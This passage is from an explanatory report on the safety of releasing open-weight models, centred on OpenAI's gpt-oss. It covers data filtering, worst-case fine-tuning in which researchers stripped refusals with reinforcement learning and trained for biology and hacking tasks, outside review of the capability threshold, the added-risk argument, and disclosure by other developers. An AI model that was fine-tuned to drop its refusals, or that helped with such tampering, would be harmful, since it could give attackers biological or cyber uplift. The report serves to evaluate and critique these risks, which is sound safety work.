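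Halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities that had trained on the full biology datasets. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general scores would predict. This is unsurprising if the same facts appear in many documents, since the model could still learn them from the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they removed nearly every document their filter flagged.

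The comparison measured the effect of the halving, so it provides little evidence about the CBRN filters. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds for one model and not another.

### Fine-tuning the model for harm

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could carry out most of the attacks in earlier sections at almost no cost.

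Their main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers trained the model further on biology questions, including those in WMDP, and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model could browse the web during training and testing, but they blocked sites that contained test answers. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate copy on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and gave it access to a browser and a command line.

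OpenAI compared the biology model with human experts and with o3, a stronger closed model whose refusals it had also removed. The table combines these results with expert scores from the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
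| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the lack of refusals. An attacker with a much smaller budget might therefore get a good part of the benefit, since removing refusals is cheap and the released model could already use a browser.

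The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the trained model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the original model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

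The biggest gap in these tests is that nobody tried to teach the model the knowledge that had been filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the documents the CBRN filters removed might have helped more than reinforcement learning, which mainly improves how a model uses what it knows or can look up. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models more directly, by training them on biology papers. The gpt-oss tests therefore give a good estimate of what one kind of well-funded attack could do, but "worst case" is too strong a description.

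### Whether the model crossed the threshold

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a model that was mostly weaker than o3 seemed to be below it too.

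Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It pointed out that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used. The judgement therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI responded by adding training data on laboratory errors and by introducing a new test, TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

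METR also asked what scores would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse. The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

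### The added-risk argument

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from open models that people could already download. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm. Wallace and colleagues weighed this more heavily than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little about an open model after publishing it.

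OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but at least one of the others came close on most tests. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models or given them a browser, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do.

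However, test scores don't measure everything that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention that some models may be easier to run and fine-tune than others. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker might find it more useful than a model with the same score that needs a cluster.

The argument also depends on when a developer makes the comparison. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI's own tests showed they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These newer models made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify, although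 it had become no safer.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on some test of dangerous capability, and a model scoring 50 would let a novice do serious harm. If each new release scores two points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. After ten releases the best open model scores 50, yet the added-risk argument would not have ruled out any of these releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

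Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold does this, and it makes the case for releasing gpt-oss much stronger than the comparison with rivals would alone. But Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues. A developer could then no longer rely on the model being too weak to be dangerous. They suggest that continued releases would probably need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and cite TAR as an example of such research.

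Open models have improved a good deal since then. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later open model, scored higher than gpt-oss on one hacking test (50.5% to 42.2%) and lower on another (40.0% to 49.5%). In 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. According to CAISI, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the simulations were different, but an open model that gets halfway through such an attack is a more serious concern than one that can't complete a simple scenario.

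### What only the developer of a closed model can do

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as having High capability in biology, in July 2025, less than a month before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI could offer the public a more dangerous model than gpt-oss because it controlled how people used the closed model.

The developer of a closed model can screen prompts and answers, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. It can also give approved customers more access than others, as Li and colleagues proposed. If someone finds a new way round the safeguards, the developer can change them for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

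A developer can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

This difference weakens the comparison between gpt-oss and o3. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. But an attacker trying to trick o3 must repeatedly get past OpenAI's other safeguards and risks losing access, while someone with gpt-oss can work undisturbed. A weaker open model could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. The same caution applies to the tests of Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that the US models compared with it had their system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

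Developers can choose a release between fully closed and fully open. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a limited group access first and watching for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. A developer could also let users run some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. That would slow the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and it's unclear how easily users could reconstruct the missing layers. If the developer eventually publishes everything, both options only postpone the decision.

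### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's tests were unusual. In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten most-downloaded developers. The table shows how many developers reported each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
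| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Some of the six described their data selection in only a few sentences, and some of those accounts covered later training rather than pretraining. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Still, none of the ten reported using tamper-resistant training, which researchers have spent years developing. One reason may be that the methods don't work well enough to justify the damage they do. Casper and colleagues also think companies have little incentive to invest in them.

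Disclosure was still uneven in late 2026. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it reported results for coding and office work and promoted the freedom to customise the model with one's own data. Those results don't show whether Amazon filtered hazardous material or tried fine-tuning the model for harm. Amazon's comparison also included Mistral Large 4, a rival open-weight model, whose score of 59.1% on a coding test is likewise no evidence either way about its safeguards.

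Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, disclosed more about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

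Moonshot said it made the cuts to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, so the released Kimi model scored just below an existing rival, yet solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. This is the same added-risk argument, and the example shows how much an open model can improve without exceeding the baseline.

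The cuts may also be easy to reverse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so removing data from that later training would leave in the weights whatever K3 had already learned. Constantin's account of the cuts mentions neither unlearning nor any attempt to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now try to restore it.
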